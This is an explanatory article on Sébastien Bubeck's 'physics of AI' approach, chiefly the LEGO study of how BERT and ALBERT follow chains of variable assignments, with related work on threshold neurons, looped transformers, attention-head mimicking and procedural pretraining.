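# Sébastien Bubeck's synthetic-task studies of transformer reasoning: LEGO and arithmetic

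## Bubeck's turn to controlled experiments on language models

Sébastien Bubeck is a machine learning theorist who spent ten years at Microsoft, where he led Microsoft Research's Machine Learning Foundations group. In 2022 and 2023 he and his colleagues trained small language models on artificial problems and studied how the models learned to solve them. Two of the resulting papers deal with multi-step reasoning. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, posted in June 2022 and revised in February 2023, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) gave their models chains of variable assignments to follow. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) turned to addition and multiplication in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* in November 2023. Bubeck is a co-author of both papers but the first author of neither.

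Both papers address the same concern, that a model may get the answers right without having learned the procedure its trainers intended. It may instead have learned another rule that gives the same answers on every problem it has seen so far. Testing the model on longer problems can often show which it learned.

### The basic terms, with one sum as the example

A language model receives the sum 235 + 412 as a row of tokens, the units into which software splits text. In this example, each digit and the plus sign is a separate token. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feedforward network updates each token's vector separately.

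Several attention heads work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how strongly that token matches each of the others, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other tokens in those proportions. To produce the last digit of the answer, 7, the network has to combine the 5 and the 2, which only attention can do. Researchers can read the attention weights from a trained model to see partly how it reaches its answers.

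This matching does not itself depend on the order of the tokens, so a head could hardly distinguish 235 from 532. Positional encoding adds information about order. In the "absolute" kind, each position in the row has its own fixed or learned vector. In the example, the 5 is at position 3 and the 2 is at position 7.

Suppose the training set contains only sums of two three-digit numbers. A model can get the last digit of every answer right by combining the digits at positions 3 and 7. This also works on three-digit problems it has never seen, and solving new problems from the same distribution is classical generalization. In 1235 + 3412, however, the last digits are at positions 4 and 9, and position 4, which held a plus sign throughout training, holds a digit. Shen and colleagues use much the same illustration. Solving problems longer than those in the training set is length generalization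 (both papers also call it length extrapolation), and a model that relies on fixed positions will fail at it.

The remaining term, pretraining, means training on a large general text corpus before training on the target task. For example, a model may process all of Wikipedia before it trains on addition. It is far from obvious whether, or why, this should help it add.

### The "physics of AI"

Bubeck's name for his approach comes from *Physics of AI*, a Microsoft Research talk that went online on February 20, 2023. In the abstract, he proposed that the science of deep learning should roughly follow physicists in exploring phenomena through controlled experiments and building theories on toy mathematical models, with reasoning that need not be fully rigorous. LEGO was his example of an experiment, and for the toy model he used an analysis of how "threshold units" arise in a very small network.

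He made the case at greater length a month later to Ashley Llorens on the first episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), released just after OpenAI announced GPT-4. He compared GPT-4 and other large models to a waterfall. Someone who stares at one sees water running in all kinds of ways, and sees it frozen in winter, but will not work out the phases of water from that. He said researchers need small experiments with water they know to be pure, free of stone and algae.

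Bubeck considered the existing tools of machine learning "kind of useless and almost irrelevant" for GPT-4. Machine learning, he said, is about teaching a machine a well-defined task, such as recognizing cats and dogs, whereas the makers of GPT-4 were trying to teach it everything. He thought training GPT-4 was closer to evolution than to the way one person learns, because the training text contains the experience of an enormous number of people.

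Part of that sweeping verdict has a concrete basis. The standard way to measure a model is to test it on data kept out of its training set, and Bubeck did not know what GPT-4's training set contained. Google had hidden an identifying code in BIG-bench, a large suite of tests, so that researchers could detect whether the tests had leaked into a model's training data. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, so a high score on BIG-bench could reflect either ability or memory, and there was no way to tell which. Bubeck added that most of the older tests were too easy for GPT-4 anyway.

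Bubeck most wanted to explain emergence, the appearance of new abilities as a network and its data grow. His example was a family of Google models that could do a little arithmetic at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), translate at around 60 billion, and explain jokes at around 500 billion. Physicists have long studied systems in which many interacting particles produce behavior that no single particle has, and he hoped that borrowing from physics would help explain emergence in networks.

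### The toy model: how a network learns a threshold

*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) is an example of the theoretical half of the program. A threshold neuron outputs zero unless its input exceeds some level. Bubeck described it in the podcast as the most basic element of reasoning, which somewhat overstates its role, though it is certainly a basic element of neural networks.

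The team set up a problem that calls for a threshold. Each data point is a row of *d* numbers, all of them random noise, with a signal added to one of them. The signal is positive or negative, and the network has to report its sign. A good network ignores small values, since those are probably noise. Ahn and colleagues used a network with only three adjustable numbers, a⁻, a⁺ and b:

f(x) = a⁻ · Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b) + a⁺ · Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b)

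ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. If b is −2, every entry between −2 and 2 contributes nothing, so learning the threshold means moving b from its starting value of zero to well below zero.

Whether that happens depends on the learning rate η, the size of the steps that gradient descent takes as it adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. With *d* = 200, b hardly moved at η = 0.000025 or at ten times that rate, but it fell at a hundred times that rate. The team ran proportionally more steps when the steps were smaller, so a lack of training time does not explain the difference.

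The explanation is instability. Early in training, the error depends approximately on a product A · g(b). A is *d* times the sum of a⁻ and a⁺, and g(b) is the average output of a ReLU unit with bias b when its input is pure noise. The error is lowest when the product is zero. Gradient descent with small steps reaches that point by shrinking A, then stops with b about where it began. Large steps overshoot, so A jumps from one side of zero to the other, and each jump pushes b down a little. As b falls, so does g(b), which flattens the valley around A = 0 until A can settle.

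Gradient descent settles in a valley only if the curvature is less than 2 divided by the step size. In the simplified model, the curvature in the direction of A is g(b)²/4, the effective step for A is 2d²η, and g(0)² is 1/(2π), so A is unstable at the start of training when η exceeds 8π/d², or about 0.0006 for *d* = 200. Ahn and colleagues proved that the outcome changes at this value. Below it, the final b differs from zero by an amount of order 1/d², while above it, b ends up below zero by an amount that does not shrink as *d* grows. The "edge of stability" in their title refers to a 2021 observation by J. Cohen and colleagues that the largest curvature in a network under training tends to rise to about 2/η and then stay near there.

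This explains a small phenomenon, and the proof covers an approximation to the early training of a three-parameter network. Ahn and colleagues returned to experiment, as Bubeck's method requires, and found the same falling biases and uneven progress in an image classifier. But Bubeck's claim in the Microsoft Research podcast that emergence is related to instability in training goes well beyond a theorem about one bias. The tools of the optimization theory in which he made his name, including gradient descent, curvature and convex functions, were still useful here.

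### From theory to OpenAI

Before 2022 Bubeck's work was mostly mathematics. He joined Microsoft Research in 2014 after three years as an assistant professor at Princeton, and his biography there lists best-paper awards for work on online decision making, convex optimization and adversarial robustness. He wrote monographs on convex optimization and on multi-armed bandits (the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs). His 2021 publications in the bibliography dblp are still largely of this kind, although one is about the robustness of two-layer neural networks.

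The LEGO paper followed in June 2022. Expectations were modest then. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck was impressed around that time that Google's Minerva model could draw a line through points on a coordinate system. The threshold paper came out in December, and in March 2023 he and his collaborators published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which describes their experiments with an early version of GPT-4.

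In Bubeck's own terms, "Sparks" comes close to staring at the waterfall. The team did not control the model's training data or know what was in it. They tried to get around this by asking for things that nobody was likely to have put online, such as a unicorn drawn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. The LEGO team had dealt with this problem by generating all the training data for the task themselves.

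The small models that came next stand somewhere in between. In June 2023, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing Python code, in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They trained it on about 6 billion tokens of web data filtered for educational value and under 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5, then on a small set of exercises. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, on the first attempt. They also ran a controlled experiment on data, at a scale where the result is also a useful product, by varying the training data while holding the size of the network fixed. A 350-million-parameter model leveled off at about 12% when trained on unfiltered code, reached nearly 18% on filtered code with far fewer training steps, and got to about 20% with the textbooks added. In September, *Textbooks Are All You Need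 II* extended the recipe to common-sense reasoning and language.

Four of the six LEGO authors (Zhang, Bubeck, Ronen Eldan and Suriya Gunasekar) also worked on phi-1. So did every author of the November 2023 arithmetic paper except Ruoqi Shen, who was at the University of Washington and worked part-time at Microsoft. The others were building small language models in the same months as they worked on the arithmetic study.

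Bubeck left for OpenAI in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he had been overseeing Microsoft's work on small language models and would work on artificial general intelligence at OpenAI. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Mathematics* (2026), a panel discussion posted in August, lists his title as "Technical Staff". In September 2026, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* identified him as the leader of OpenAI's math team. In the 2023 podcast, he had named proving new theorems as something GPT-4 did not do. AI has since done so. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

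### What a synthetic task offers, and its price

Zhang and colleagues said they stepped back from large models because developers collect hundreds of billions of tokens from many sources, which leaves nobody with much control over the data. With a synthetic task, the researchers write the program that produces the problems, so they can calculate things they could not calculate for GPT-4. Shen and colleagues, for example, calculated that their training set covered more than a tenth of all possible multiplications of very small numbers, so they did not treat good scores on those as evidence of understanding.

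The answers are also exact. The product of two numbers is either right or wrong, which makes it easier to grade than a film review (Bubeck's example in the podcast), which may differ from the reference text because it is worse or because it is better. The experimenter can also change one thing at a time, which leaves few possible causes if the result changes. Zhang and colleagues could compare two architectures on identical problems, and Shen and colleagues could keep model and dataset size fixed while changing how the digits were written.

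The experiments obviously lose realism, because sums and chains of assignments, unlike ordinary prose, have a tiny vocabulary, no ambiguity and few tokens that don't matter. The loss of scale is harder to assess, and it weakens the waterfall comparison. A glass of pure water is the same substance as the waterfall, but the 124-million-parameter network that Shen and colleagues used shares GPT-4's basic architecture without its size or data. Bubeck attributed GPT-4's abilities to its size and varied data. If some abilities appear only above 60 billion parameters, no experiment at 124 million will show them.

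Small experiments are more reliable for questions about the architecture itself, such as which rules a transformer can represent and which of them training tends to find first, but researchers still have to check the answers on larger systems. Zhang and colleagues did one such check when they used their observations from LEGO to design a form of attention that needs less compute, then tried it in full language-model pretraining. Researchers can also gradually make the artificial data more realistic. In *Towards a Science of AI*, a talk at the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, Barkeshli (2026) proposed studying AI systems through synthetic data with adjustable complexity.

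## Following a chain of assignments: which models go beyond their training length

LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Each problem is a set of short statements, such as b = −a, that define variables in terms of one another. The task is to give the value of every variable.

The general definition uses a group, which is a set of reversible actions where doing one action and then another always amounts to a single action from the same set. A group G acts on a set X of values. Each statement, or clause, has the form a = gx, where a is a variable, g is an action from G, and x is either a value or another variable. If x has the value y, then a has the value g(y). In the main version of the task there are two values, 1 and −1, and two actions: + leaves a value alone and − flips its sign. Zhang and colleagues give this example:

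a=+1; b=-a; e=+b; d=-f; c=+d; f=+e

The first three clauses give a = 1, b = −1 and e = −1. The fourth can't be resolved yet because it defines d in terms of f, which isn't defined until the last clause. That clause gives f = −1, and then d = 1 and c = 1. The clauses always form a single chain (here a, b, e, f, d, c), but they appear in random order, so the solver has to search for the next link. The team numbered the variables by their place in the chain, starting from zero, so a is variable #0 and c is variable #5.

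Most of the experiments used chains of 12 clauses, with 120,000 problems for training and another 12,000 for testing. The models read a whole problem at once and generate no intermediate steps, so all the reasoning has to happen in one pass through the network. After the last layer, a simple classifier takes the vector for the first token of each clause and outputs 1 or −1.

### Longer chains in inputs of the same length

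Each clause takes up five tokens, so a model trained only on 6-clause problems would never have used the positions in the second half of a 12-clause problem. If it were tested for length generalization on 12 clauses, it might fail for that reason alone.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using 12 clauses in every training problem and giving the model the correct values of only the first six variables in the chain, #0 to #5. They then measured accuracy on all 12. Because the clauses are in random order, the six labelled ones appear throughout the input, and every position gets trained. A model that fails on #6 has therefore failed to take a seventh step. "Longer" has a narrower meaning in this design, though, because the chain gets longer while the text stays the same length. The model also sees the later clauses throughout training, without being given their values.

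### BERT and ALBERT from a random start

The team compared BERT and ALBERT, two 12-layer language models from Google with nearly the same design. BERT has separate weights for each layer, whereas ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12.

BERT and ALBERT both learned to solve new problems when trained with labels for all 12 variables. When only the first six (#0 to #5) had labels, both models still learned those six. On #6, the first variable without a label, BERT did only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing, and it did no better than guessing on later variables. ALBERT was nearly perfect on #6 and #7 and above chance on #8.

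These figures come from a single run, and accuracy varied considerably between runs. The team showed three runs of each model, with different data and random starting weights, and attributed the variation to a training set that is small for networks of this size. ALBERT generalized better in all three, so the ranking is more reliable than the number of extra variables.

### Is ALBERT running a loop?

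A person would probably solve a LEGO problem by repeatedly finding a variable that the known values determine and working it out. Programmers call this a "for-loop". ALBERT's design suits it because the network applies the same layer repeatedly, so once that layer has learned to carry out one step, it will carry out another when it is applied again. In BERT, the layer that would take the seventh step has its own weights, and no training label depended on that step.

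The training curves fit this explanation. ALBERT could solve #6 as soon as it had learned #0 to #5, while BERT's accuracy on #6 rose slowly, long after it had learned the labelled variables.

For a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a variable's value from its vector at that layer, while the network stays unchanged. If the model works as a loop, variables further along the chain should become readable at later layers, at a steady rate. ALBERT's pattern was not perfectly regular, but it was clearly closer to a straight line than BERT's. A probe can show that a value is present, but not that the network uses it.

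The team also tried to encourage looping. Once a loop has resolved every variable, further repetitions should change nothing, so a looping model should give the same answers at different depths. They trained ALBERT with a random depth between 6 and 12 layers for each batch and tested it at 12. It generalized clearly better to longer chains.

ALBERT also has far fewer parameters than BERT, which might force it to learn a simpler rule. To test this, the team built a "thin" BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT by shrinking its vectors to 96 numbers. It could not learn even the training task, and its accuracy on #2 was still near 50% after 200 passes through the data. So having few parameters is not enough, though this is a weak control because ALBERT's vectors are eight times as wide and the team kept the full-size model's other training settings.

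Other results in the same paper are evidence against a strict loop with one step per layer. When the team lengthened the chains to 20 clauses and labelled the first 14, a pretrained 12-layer BERT did very well on the remaining six, even though it has too few layers to take 20 steps at one per layer. Zhang and colleagues suggested that training on longer chains may lead a model to a more compact method. They also found that the depth needed to learn a task grows more slowly than the length of the chain.

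One such method is to merge clauses. For example, b = −a and e = +b combine to give e = −a, and a network can merge clauses like this along the whole chain at once. Each round of merging doubles the distance covered, so five rounds would cover 20 clauses. The team did not establish whether BERT does this.

### A shortcut to the last variable

A model can solve for the last variable in the chain without following the chain. In the example, c is easy to spot because it is the only letter that occurs once. Its value is 1 if the whole problem contains an even number of minus signs and −1 if it contains an odd number. There are two here, so c = 1.

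Models starting from random weights seem to discover this rule. When Zhang and colleagues gave labels for all 12 variables, accuracy on #11 rose before accuracy on almost all the others. It then fell, and later rose again along with the rest, as if the models had dropped the shortcut for a method that worked on every variable. (Pretrained models did not show the early rise, and neither did models that had first gone through the team's mimicking procedure.)

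The team then tested whether the shortcut does harm. They trained one group of models with labels for variables #0 to #4 and another with labels for the same five variables plus #11. The second group did worse on the first unlabelled variables, #5 for BERT and #6 for ALBERT, despite having strictly more information.

Small changes to a problem would break the shortcut. If the clause b=-a appears twice, the example has three minus signs and the rule gives c = −1, although c is still 1. A side branch such as g=-a has the same effect. If a problem contained two separate chains, the rule would count their minus signs together. Following the chain works in all these cases.

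But the parity rule cannot explain why BERT failed in the main experiment. The models had no label for #11 there, and counting all the minus signs does not help predict the first six variables. BERT must have learned some other rule that stops working after #5, and the LEGO paper does not identify it.

The team also tried a harder version where no parity rule is available. It uses the six symmetries of a triangle, where order matters, since rotating and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating. Models starting from random weights had trouble learning even the labelled variables, and no model got more than one variable beyond them.

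### Learning one task after another

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, used the triangle's three reflections to test whether a model can reuse what it has learned. Each reflection, paired with doing nothing, behaves exactly like − and +, which gives three tasks with the same structure but different symbols. Redman and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT on the tasks in turn, using chains of four variables, and tested both models on chains of six.

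BERT and ALBERT differed again. Both learned the first task, but BERT was at chance on the fifth and sixth variables, while ALBERT could solve them. ALBERT then learned the second and third tasks faster than the first. BERT benefited less, and in one run out of four it failed to learn the new tasks at all.

Redman and colleagues also varied the number of layers. ALBERT needed at least four layers to handle four-variable chains. BERT could manage with two, given enough attention heads, so it cannot have been working out one variable per layer. In small versions of the models with one head per layer, the tokens of each clause in ALBERT attended mostly to the preceding clause, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, attention collapsed onto a single token in the first clause. They call these patterns signs of a loop and a shortcut, respectively, but acknowledge that they did not intervene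 in the networks to confirm either.

They doubt that parameter count explains the difference, partly because of the thin BERT and partly because none of their smaller BERT models generalized as well as the full ALBERT.

Even with shared weights, ALBERT dropped to nearly 0% on an old task after moving on to a new one, as did BERT. Mixing in 1% of the old training data almost entirely prevented this. Both models also struggled to combine what they had learned separately. On problems that mixed actions from all the tasks, a small ALBERT reached about 35% on the fifth variable, or nearly 60% with old data mixed in, compared with 85% when it trained on mixed problems from the start. Gradually combining the tasks in the training data brought ALBERT close to that level, but it did not do the same for BERT, which apparently could not unlearn its first solution.

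### Looking inside the loop

Researchers now call networks like ALBERT looped transformers, and several groups studied them in 2026. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, ran the most direct test of the for-loop idea. Each of their problems lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the network must find the node a given number of steps from a starting point. The task resembles LEGO, but with 16 possible values at every step and no signs to count. They compared a block of four layers applied eight times with an ordinary network of 32 separate layers, which had eight times as many parameters.

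At the first learning rate, the looped network solved the task in all five runs and the ordinary one in none. At about a third of that rate, the looped network again solved it in all five, and the ordinary one in four. So the ordinary network can represent a solution, but training finds it under a narrower range of conditions. This is a reason for caution about LEGO, because Zhang and colleagues used one learning rate for every model. That choice could account for the thin BERT's failure to learn. It is less likely to account for the full BERT's failure beyond its training length, since that model learned its labelled variables well.

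The two networks also solved the task differently. Probes on the looped network detected the intermediate nodes one after another, a few layers apart. On a four-step problem in the ordinary network, they detected only the starting node for the first 25 layers, then all the steps between layers 26 and 30.

Sesodia and colleagues then intervened on the looped network's internal state, which the LEGO experiments had not done. Partway through a problem, they replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a second problem that had the same cycle but a different starting node. The network continued from that state and gave the second problem's answer, so it was evidently using the intermediate nodes. The swap worked every time after the second repetition in two of the three runs they tested, and after the sixth in the other.

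The number of steps per repetition varies, though. When the network had 16 repetitions for eight steps, most runs took about one step per repetition, but with only four repetitions it took several steps in each.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped networks to compute the running product of a list of group elements and found that they advanced at roughly the slowest speed that would let them finish. A network trained with as many repetitions as list items handled one item per repetition, and one trained with half as many repetitions handled two. This suggests why random depth may have helped ALBERT. A model that sometimes has only six layers for six variables has to resolve at least one variable per layer, which leaves layers to spare when it runs with 12. This explanation is a guess, and on parity problems the networks in the 2026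 study never went slower than one item per repetition anyway.

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found a single looped network that moved one node per repetition on some graphs and two on others.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a better version of the thin-BERT control. They kept the depth at 12 layers, divided the layers among 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 sets of weights, and tested the networks on lists twice as long as those in training. When they narrowed the networks to keep the parameter count constant, 12 separate sets did worst, with 15% accuracy against 21% for full sharing on one group. On a harder group, networks with three or more sets did not learn at all. But when they kept the width constant, full sharing lost its advantage, scoring 21% against 26%. This second comparison, in which full sharing did worse, is the closer match to LEGO because BERT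 and ALBERT have the same width. The tasks differ in several ways, including the newer study's use of labels at every position, and weight sharing probably does not help on every task.

### Where the loop breaks down

Sesodia and colleagues trained on every number of steps they tested, so their experiment shows how a loop works but not how far beyond its training length it keeps working. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, tested this with looped networks that follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. After training on chains of up to 11 steps, the networks could handle 14 steps but became unreliable on much longer chains.

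One cause is that the network can lose the ability to use a value that can still be read from its internal state. In one of the two designs, a probe-like readout still identified an old intermediate entity 97% of the time, but the network's score for taking the next step from it had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one particular vector to the old state restored the score. In the other design, the state at the answer position deteriorated as problems got longer. Replacing it with the state from a shorter version of the same problem raised accuracy on the next step from 5.5% to 83.6%.

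The networks also rarely recovered from a mistake, so small error rates compound. With a 3% chance of error at each step, a chain of 30 steps is correct only about 40% of the time. This may be why ALBERT's accuracy on LEGO declined over two or three variables, whereas a perfect loop would have stayed accurate to the end of the chain.

Liang and colleagues also found that correct answers on longer problems do not prove that a network is taking the intended steps. In some of their arithmetic tasks, different intermediate values lead to the same final answer, so the network does not need to distinguish them. It generalized to longer problems even though the early intermediate values were barely readable. This problem affects LEGO less, because the LEGO team scored every variable in the chain and because neither + nor − maps two different values to the same one.

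### Writing the steps down

A model can also loop by writing out the value of each variable before moving on to the next. It then goes through all its layers again for every step, so depth no longer limits the length of the chain. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) analyzed this case mathematically for LEGO, using a one-layer transformer with no positional encoding.

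At each step the model has to find two earlier clauses, one that gives the current variable's value and one that defines the next variable. The feedforward network then applies the action in the same way, however long the problem is. Attention is less reliable on longer problems because some of it can go to the additional irrelevant clauses. How far the model generalizes depends on how sharply training has focused its attention.

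Huang and colleagues proved that how far a model can go beyond its training length depends on the group action. In the easier case, exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as with + and −. A model trained on chains of one and two steps can then solve chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In the harder case, the actions are all the permutations of the values. With five values, 24 permutations take one value to another, so the model can attend to the wrong clause and still get the right answer. Training does not correct this, so attention stays less focused, and the guarantee covers only chains up to twice as long as those in training.

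However, a model that solves chains of twice its training length can train on its own written solutions and then solve chains twice as long again. Huang and colleagues proved that this doubling continues until no variable names are left, and their experiments showed the same pattern. The proof assumes that most attention weights are fixed at zero and that the feedforward and attention parts of the network are trained in separate stages.

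The triangle version of LEGO is the easier kind by this definition, because exactly one symmetry takes any given position of the triangle to any other. Yet the models that had to solve it in a single pass never got more than one variable past their training length, probably because they had trouble fitting all the steps into one pass. A scratchpad makes that unnecessary.

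## Attention patterns and what pretraining contributed

BERT solves long LEGO chains much better if it has first been trained on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues took Google's published BERT, already trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and trained it further on the same 12-clause problems as before, with six labelled variables. They compared it with a network of the same design that started from random weights. The pretrained network solved more of the unlabelled variables and needed far fewer passes through the data. It did better in all three runs they showed.

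Some of that lead may come from the team's use of a single learning rate, 0.00005, which is typical for adapting a pretrained BERT but low for training from random weights. Even with pretraining, BERT learned only the two labeled variables when trained on 8-clause chains with no labels for the rest.

Pretrained BERT did just as well when the team replaced "=" and "-" with arbitrary tokens, which suggests that its performance doesn't depend on having already learned what those symbols mean.

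### Association and manipulation heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked at pretrained BERT's attention weights on a LEGO problem, before any LEGO training. In some heads, each token attended to other occurrences of the same token, wherever they were, a pattern the team called "association". In others, each token attended to its near neighbours, a pattern they called "manipulation".

A network can resolve "a=+1; b=-a" with these two patterns. In the first clause, a manipulation head carries the + and the 1 to a, and the feedforward network computes a = 1. An association head then links the two occurrences of a, which gives the second one the value 1. A manipulation head carries this value and the minus sign to b, and the feedforward network flips the sign to give b = −1. If the next clause is c=+b, the last two steps repeat with b in place of a.

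Other researchers had already described heads that attend to nearby tokens. Zhang and colleagues believed they were the first to show the importance of association. They also noticed heads that "broadcast", in which every token attends to the special tokens that BERT's software adds at the start of the input and at the end of each segment. These heads play no part in LEGO, but they probably matter for language.

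### Mimicking the heads without any text

Pretrained BERT differs from a random network in many ways, so the presence of these heads does not prove that they cause its advantage. The team tested whether they do by giving a random network the two attention patterns without any of the pretraining text, a procedure they called mimicking.

The researchers picked two heads at random in each layer, one for association and one for manipulation, and left the other heads unconstrained. They then fed the network sequences of random tokens. For each sequence, they wrote down the attention weights the two heads should produce as two tables, each with a row and a column for every position.

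In the association table, an entry is 1 if two different positions hold the same token and 0 otherwise. In the manipulation table, each row has the numbers 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 centred on the token's own position and zeros elsewhere. The team divided each row by its sum to turn it into attention weights. For the random sequence k p k m k, the first k should then give half its attention to each of the other two. Most manipulation rows become 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1. The exact numbers hardly mattered, as long as the pattern was local and the same at every position.

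Training then pulled the two heads towards their targets. To measure the remaining difference, the team used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of weights are identical and grows as they move apart. For attention weights p and target weights q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The mimicking loss adds up this divergence for both heads in every layer, averaged over the positions in a sequence and over random sequences:

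L = E [ Σₗ (1/T) Σₜ ( KL(Pₗₜ ‖ Mₜ) + KL(Qₗₜ ‖ Aₜ) ) ]

E is the average over random sequences, T is the sequence length, and l and t index layers and positions. Pₗₜ and Qₗₜ are the weights that the manipulation and association heads in layer l produce for position t, and Mₜ and Aₜ are the matching rows of the two target tables. As written, the loss is infinite because the targets contain zeros and a head's weights are never exactly zero, so the team's code presumably smooths the targets. The loss fell almost to zero in a tiny fraction of the time pretraining takes, and the team then trained the network on LEGO as usual.

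Mimicking recovered much of the benefit of pretraining. The team guessed that pretrained networks, like mimicking ones, avoid the parity shortcut because they learn the whole chain in the time a randomly initialized network takes to find the shortcut. Pretraining helped more on the triangle version of LEGO than on the main task, and mimicking matched or beat it there.

So the two patterns are enough for much of the gain on LEGO. This result is narrow, because the team designed LEGO to need exactly these two operations. A network could not learn historical facts from random tokens, for example. The team did not report two experiments that would have made the case stronger. One would train heads to produce an irrelevant pattern, to see whether any such warm-up helps. The other would disable the association heads in pretrained BERT, to see whether its advantage disappears.

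### The LEGO attention module

The heads in pretrained BERT are so regular that a program can compute their attention weights without learning them. Zhang and colleagues used this to design an attention layer for language models that needs less computation. For manipulation, the layer uses a convolution, which combines each token with its neighbours in a 21-token span, using the same learned weights at every position. Three more heads have fixed attention weights, one for association and two for broadcasting to the special tokens. These weights depend only on which tokens are in the input, so every layer can share them.

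Version v0 has only these parts, while v1 has a narrower convolution and adds three ordinary heads. The team pretrained both versions from scratch with BERT's usual data and settings, then tested them on SQuAD, where a model answers questions by picking out words from a passage. The F1 score measures how well those words overlap with the correct answer.

| Network | Ordinary heads per layer | Validation loss (lower is better) | SQuAD F1 (higher is better) |
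|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 | 1.49 | 88.2 |
| LEGO v0 | 0 | 1.66 | 82.5 |
| LEGO v1 | 3 | 1.47 | 88.1 |

Version v0 learned quickly at first and then fell behind, which suggests that language needs some attention that adapts to context in ways these patterns cannot. Three ordinary heads per layer were enough to close the gap.

The saving comes mostly from the attention scores, which measure how well each pair of tokens matches. Version v0 computes none, and v1 computes them for three heads per layer instead of 12. Based on the layer sizes the team listed, v0's convolution and fixed heads need about 0.93 million weights per layer, while BERT's heads use 1.77 million to compute their scores and the information they pass on. The saving for the whole network is proportionally smaller because the unchanged feedforward networks hold most of the weights in each layer. The team tested one size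 of network on one task besides pretraining, and left a fuller evaluation for later.

More recent results suggest that fixing some heads' attention patterns can speed up training modestly. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head's attention varied from one input to another. Halfway through training, they fixed each head in the least variable quarter at its average pattern. In a 124-million-parameter model, the remaining training steps ran 1.056 times as fast, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.77%. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the steps ran 1.068 times as fast, and perplexity rose by 0.51%.

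The frozen heads were mostly not manipulation heads. They spread their attention more widely than other heads in the same layers and gave less of it to the most recent tokens. They could not do association either, because that requires attention to depend on which tokens are in the text, and a frozen pattern depends only on position.

### Network A and network B

The LEGO paper suggests that pretraining may help on very different tasks by providing a "simple" better initialization rather than complex knowledge. Bubeck drew a grander conclusion in the March 2023 Microsoft Research podcast, where he used the LEGO project to answer Ashley Llorens's question about Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation.

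Bubeck described two networks that learn to solve systems of linear equations. Network A trains only on equations, and network B trains on equations plus Wikipedia. B was "much, much, much better", although he said classical thinking predicts that it will do worse because it has more to learn. After training on systems with three variables, B could solve systems with four or five, and A could not. In Bubeck's view, the diverse data had forced B to come up with "unifying principles", components of intelligence that it could combine to solve the task. He dismissed the idea that B did better because it had read the Wikipedia page on linear equations.

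The retelling simplifies the experiment in several ways. LEGO doesn't require manipulating coefficients or solving equations simultaneously, although each clause is technically a linear equation and Bubeck had used the phrase "simple linear systems of equations" in the abstract of his February talk. In the experiment, network B trained on text first and then on LEGO, rather than on both at once. The numbers of variables were also different.

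The most important omission is the mimicking experiment, in which a third network, trained on random tokens and then on LEGO, got much of B's advantage without any diverse data. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that diversity made the difference.

Still, in both accounts, pretraining helps with LEGO by giving the network general-purpose parts it can reuse, without teaching it anything about equations. Association and manipulation could well be the components that Bubeck said the network combines. The accounts differ on how much it takes to produce such parts. Training on varied text evidently produced them in BERT, but mimicking produced them with far less computation. But the team knew which patterns to install only because they had seen them in a network trained on varied text, and for a task less transparent than LEGO, researchers may not know what to install.

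### Pretraining on data without meaning

Researchers have since tested the idea more broadly by pretraining networks on artificial data, such as nested brackets or lists with repeated items. This data contains no knowledge of the world, so any benefit must come from something other than such knowledge.

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues pretrained small transformers on such tasks, then transferred all or some of the weights to a new network. After pretraining on copying a sequence, transferring all the weights gave 18.8% accuracy on a memory-retrieval test, while transferring only the attention layers gave 99.0%. This fits the LEGO team's focus on attention. But on addition with the digits reversed, the feedforward weights transferred better than the attention weights, so useful structure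 can be in either type of layer.

They also shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which destroys any pattern but keeps the same range of values. This greatly reduced the benefit for retrieval and addition, while sorting and language modelling kept part of theirs. A "better initialization" can therefore mean either weights with a useful structure or merely weights of a suitable size. *Procedural Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on the same approach, reports that shuffling the artificial sequences themselves removes the benefit on algorithmic tasks.

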